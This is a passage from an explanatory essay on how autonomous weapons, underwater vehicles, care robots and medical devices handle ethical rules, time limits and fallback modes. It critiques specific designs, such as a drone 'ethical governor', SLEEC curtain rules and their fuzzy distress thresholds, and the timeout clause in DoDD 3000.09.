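In the other scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The target's importance was 2 out of 5, which allowed only low collateral damage. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged the hospital or the apartments, and found one that spared both with a 500-pound bomb. The people in the taxi might still have died. Many lawyers would want to know why that counted as low damage, and the only basis for it is a table that the governor's designers filled in with hypothetical values.

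These demonstrations show that the steps fit together. The designers required the governor to work in real time but reported no running times, so the demonstrations are poor evidence about timing. If the governor has four weapons and 10,000 release points to consider, and each pair takes a millisecond, the search lasts 40 seconds. A taxi moving at 45 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in that time, and the designers' figures gave the bomb a radius of about 600 metres for harm to civilians. A street that was empty when the search began could be full of traffic when the bomb falls. The governor rebuilds its evidence for each new proposal, but that helps only if the search is short.

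The governor also depends on what its sensors detect and its maps include. It holds fire by default, but a prohibition takes effect only if some statement triggers it. If a clinic opened last week and isn't on the map, the governor has no statement that the target is near a medical facility, so the rule that protects hospitals doesn't apply. The check on prohibitions is therefore permissive toward anything missing from the drone's data, even though the governor as a whole is restrictive.

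### A mission with a planned response to every outcome

Engineers at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, use an approach that doesn't require an unmanned vehicle to reason about ethics. A commander writes orders in which every task has a planned successor, much as a captain would brief a crew, and a program called a mission execution engine works through them. Their main example is an underwater vehicle with five goals.

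| Goal | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | go to 2 | go to 3 |
| 2. Take a sample in area A | go to 3 | go to 5 |
| 3. Search area B | go to 4 | go to 4 |
| 4. Meet another vehicle in area C | go to 5 | go to 5 |
| 5. Return to base | mission complete | abort |

These orders allow 18 runs, few enough for a commander to rehearse each before launch. The engineers then added another possible outcome for every goal, which is that the vehicle is about to violate a constraint. Constraints can apply to the whole mission or to single goals. For example, the vehicle has to keep 1,000 metres away from shipping lanes or stay at least 20 metres deep, and it must be able to detect ships within 5,000 metres. When a violation is imminent, the vehicle switches from its current goal to the one the commander has named for that case.

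The mission has to end because the engineers forbid loops in the orders. Rehearsing every possible run becomes impractical for long missions, since 20 goals in a row with three outcomes each allow about 3.5 billion runs. But the next goal depends only on the current goal and its outcome, so a commander can still check all 60 branches one by one.

A single goal may require a more difficult computation. To search an unmapped area, for example, the vehicle moves from cell to cell and backtracks when it gets stuck. This involves loops, and the engineers acknowledge that such a procedure has no general guarantee of ending. They therefore give each goal a time limit. A search that exceeds the limit counts as a failure, and the orders already specify what comes next.

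This is a better use of a timer than reporting "unknown", because the commander has considered a late result beforehand as one more way a search can fail. The same idea would suit an ethical reasoner. A robot could have the goal "Determine whether the vehicle ahead is an ambulance" with a five-second limit, and orders to take a detour if it reaches no verdict in time.

The engine takes 14 lines in Prolog, a logic programming language, and the orders for an example mission take 28. In the tests, a tester typed in whether each goal had succeeded, failed or met a constraint, and the engine output the next goal. In one run the tester reported a constraint every time, and the engine went from the search in area A to the meeting, then to the return, and finally aborted.

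The School had earlier tested related control software at sea on two small unmanned submarines, Phoenix and Aries. Neither had the branch for constraint violations, so those trials support the general architecture but not its ethical part. The engine also acts on whatever outcome the vehicle reports. If the sonar misses a fishing boat, the vehicle reports no violation and continues. Somebody also has to define what "abort" means in the orders, including whether a disabled vehicle in a shipping lane should surface, sink or stay where it is.

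### The American rule for weapons that run out of time

The US directive on autonomous weapons, DoDD 3000.09, requires a weapon to break off an engagement or consult an operator if the engagement exceeds its limits. The 2012 version applied this rule to time limits, and the 2023 version extended it to limits on area. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists the time frame among the things that tests of a weapon's hardware and software must establish, so developers cannot treat it as just an instruction to the crew.

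The rule offers two fallbacks, asking a person or stopping the engagement. If the enemy jams the radio link, the weapon can't ask, but it can still stop. Its reasoner can therefore use any logic, provided that a separate clock can end the engagement.

It is uncertain whether the rule still stands in December 2026. The presidential memorandum of 5 June allowed 90 days for an update, a period that ended on 3 September. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether a new version has appeared since then or whether it keeps this clause. The 2023 revision kept the clause, which is some reason to expect the next one to keep it too. But CSIS reports that the memorandum also requires a review every year, so a designer can no longer assume that the wording will stay the same for the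 life of the weapon.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary of defense and asked how the department would reduce the risks if the revised policy shortened testing or limited operators' judgement over the use of force. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that significantly weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. Shorter testing would be a particular problem for checking timing, because rare delays show up only in long trials.

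### Rules for a care robot

A care robot has to deal with small matters of privacy and comfort as well as matters of life and death. In 2022 Beverley Townsend and colleagues proposed a way for lawyers, ethicists and care staff to write rules for such cases. These are called SLEEC rules because they can be social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural. Each rule has a trigger, a response and a chain of exceptions, each beginning with "unless".

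In a standard example, a user asks a robot to open the curtains. The robot should do so unless the user is undressed, in which case it should leave them closed and explain why. Under a later exception, it should open them anyway if the user is highly distressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) rewrites the rule as an if-then-else chain that gives one response in each of four cases.

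| Dressed? | Highly distressed? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | opens the curtains |
| yes | yes | opens the curtains |
| no | no | leaves them closed |
| no | yes | opens the curtains |

The rewriting avoids an ambiguity. Earlier formal versions treated "unless" as "or", so "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" became "the robot opens the curtains or the user is undressed". That formula is also true if the robot opens the curtains while the user is undressed, which the exception should prevent. But in the new version, the robot no longer tells the user why the curtains stay closed.

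Rules from different experts can conflict. Suppose a lawyer adds that the robot must never expose an undressed user to people outside. Adding a letter for "someone is outside" makes eight cases, and a program can check them all. It finds a conflict when the user is undressed and highly distressed while someone is outside, because one rule requires the robot to open the curtains and the other forbids it. The experts can then decide which rule should take priority before the robot faces that situation.

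Whether a conflict check always ends depends on how much the rules can express. If the rules use only a fixed list of yes-or-no conditions, the check is a propositional satisfiability problem and always ends. Nicolas Troquard, Inverardi and colleagues took a similar approach when they translated SLEEC rules into classical logic.

Other rules involve timing. One might require the robot to open the curtains within ten seconds of a request, and another to wait 30 seconds after waking the user before letting in light. These conflict only if the request comes soon after the user wakes, so a checker must consider sequences of events. Sinem Getir Yaman and colleagues translate timed rules into a model of processes and explore its states with a model checker. That search ends if the model has finitely many states, though it may run out of memory first.

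Nick Feng, Lina Marsso and colleagues built another checker, LEGOS-SLEEC, which looks for conflicts and redundant rules by testing satisfiability in a first-order logic of events. That logic is undecidable in general, so the search is guaranteed to end only with a bound on the events it considers. A report of "no conflict" then covers only histories within that bound. If the check takes too long, the experts can simplify a rule.

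### How distressed is "highly distressed"?

Even if a rule has no conflicts, somebody has to say when a user counts as dressed or highly distressed. Assadi and Inverardi do this with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1.

For clothing, users give each kind of garment a value and set a threshold. In the example, a top is worth 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a dress 1 and socks 0.1, and the threshold is 0.8. A second pair of socks adds nothing. A top and trousers total 0.9, so someone wearing both counts as dressed.

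The procedure that Assadi and Inverardi print for this calculation doesn't quite carry it out. It adds the highest value to the total but doesn't remove that value from the list until the next pass, and it makes at most as many passes as there are garments. With a top and trousers, it adds the value for the trousers on the first pass, removes it on the second, and stops at 0.5 without counting the top. The user therefore counts as undressed, and the curtains stay closed. The limit on passes guarantees termination, but it stops the calculation before it reaches the right answer. A designer could easily fix this by having the program remove each value as soon as it adds it.

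For distress, the robot measures blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature and takes the user's age into account. It assigns each to overlapping categories, such as medium and high, to some degree. Rules then connect every combination of categories with low, medium or high distress, which have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The program gives each rule $i$ a weight $w_i$, the degree to which its least satisfied condition holds, and takes a weighted average of the rules' values $D_i$:

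$$D^* = \frac{\sum_i D_i\, w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If $D^*$ is above 0.6, the user counts as highly distressed and the robot opens the curtains. The calculation always ends, and quickly, because it goes through only $3^4 = 81$ combinations.

Assadi and Inverardi report a result of 0.635 for one case and interpret it as high distress because they take high to outweigh medium above 0.6. But if only medium and high rules apply, the formula gives them equal weight at 0.65, so at 0.635 medium still outweighs high, by 55 per cent to 45. The formula doesn't determine where the threshold should be, which is a moral choice about how readily the robot should give up a user's privacy.

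The paper's heart-rate thresholds are also open to doubt. For a 40-year-old, it treats a rate between 90 and 153 as medium and only rates above 180 as fully high. Those figures match the usual range for exercise, 50 to 85 per cent of a maximum of 180. A terrified patient lying in bed with a pulse of 110 would count as medium.

Assadi and Inverardi present the method as a way to resolve ethical dilemmas, but the exception for distress had already resolved this one. Fuzzy logic adds a way to apply a vague word consistently, which is useful for a robot that has to act. They have not reported a trial with a robot or with patients. The formula also gives no number if no rule applies, such as when a sensor has failed, so even this very fast reasoner needs a fallback.

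### Fallback modes in medical devices

Medical engineers have long had to plan for failed sensors. In a closed-loop device, a controller measures something about the patient and adjusts the treatment without waiting for a doctor. An automated insulin pump, for example, changes the dose as the patient's glucose rises and falls. The international standard for such controllers is IEC 60601-1-10, and the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on them in 2023. Both use the term "fallback mode" for the state that a device enters when it can no longer control the treatment as intended, such as when it loses its sensor signal.

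The right fallback differs between devices. A weapon can usually default to doing nothing, but if an insulin pump stops, a patient who produces no insulin can become seriously ill within hours. A pump that loses its glucose readings also shouldn't continue with a dose it had raised for a meal, because the patient's glucose could fall dangerously low. It can instead alert the patient and return to a steady background rate that a doctor and the patient have set beforehand.

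These documents concern the control of bodily variables such as glucose, not reasoning about consent. A robot that cannot settle whether its patient has refused a drug has a different problem from the usual loss of a sensor signal, and returning to a preset dose would be wrong if he did refuse. The hospital can still plan for this case in the same way. The robot could keep the drug ready, call a nurse and ask the patient again, with a time limit for each step that depends on the drug. A vitamin pill can wait until morning, but for a drug that the patient needs within minutes, the hospital has to make sure that a nurse is close enough to come.
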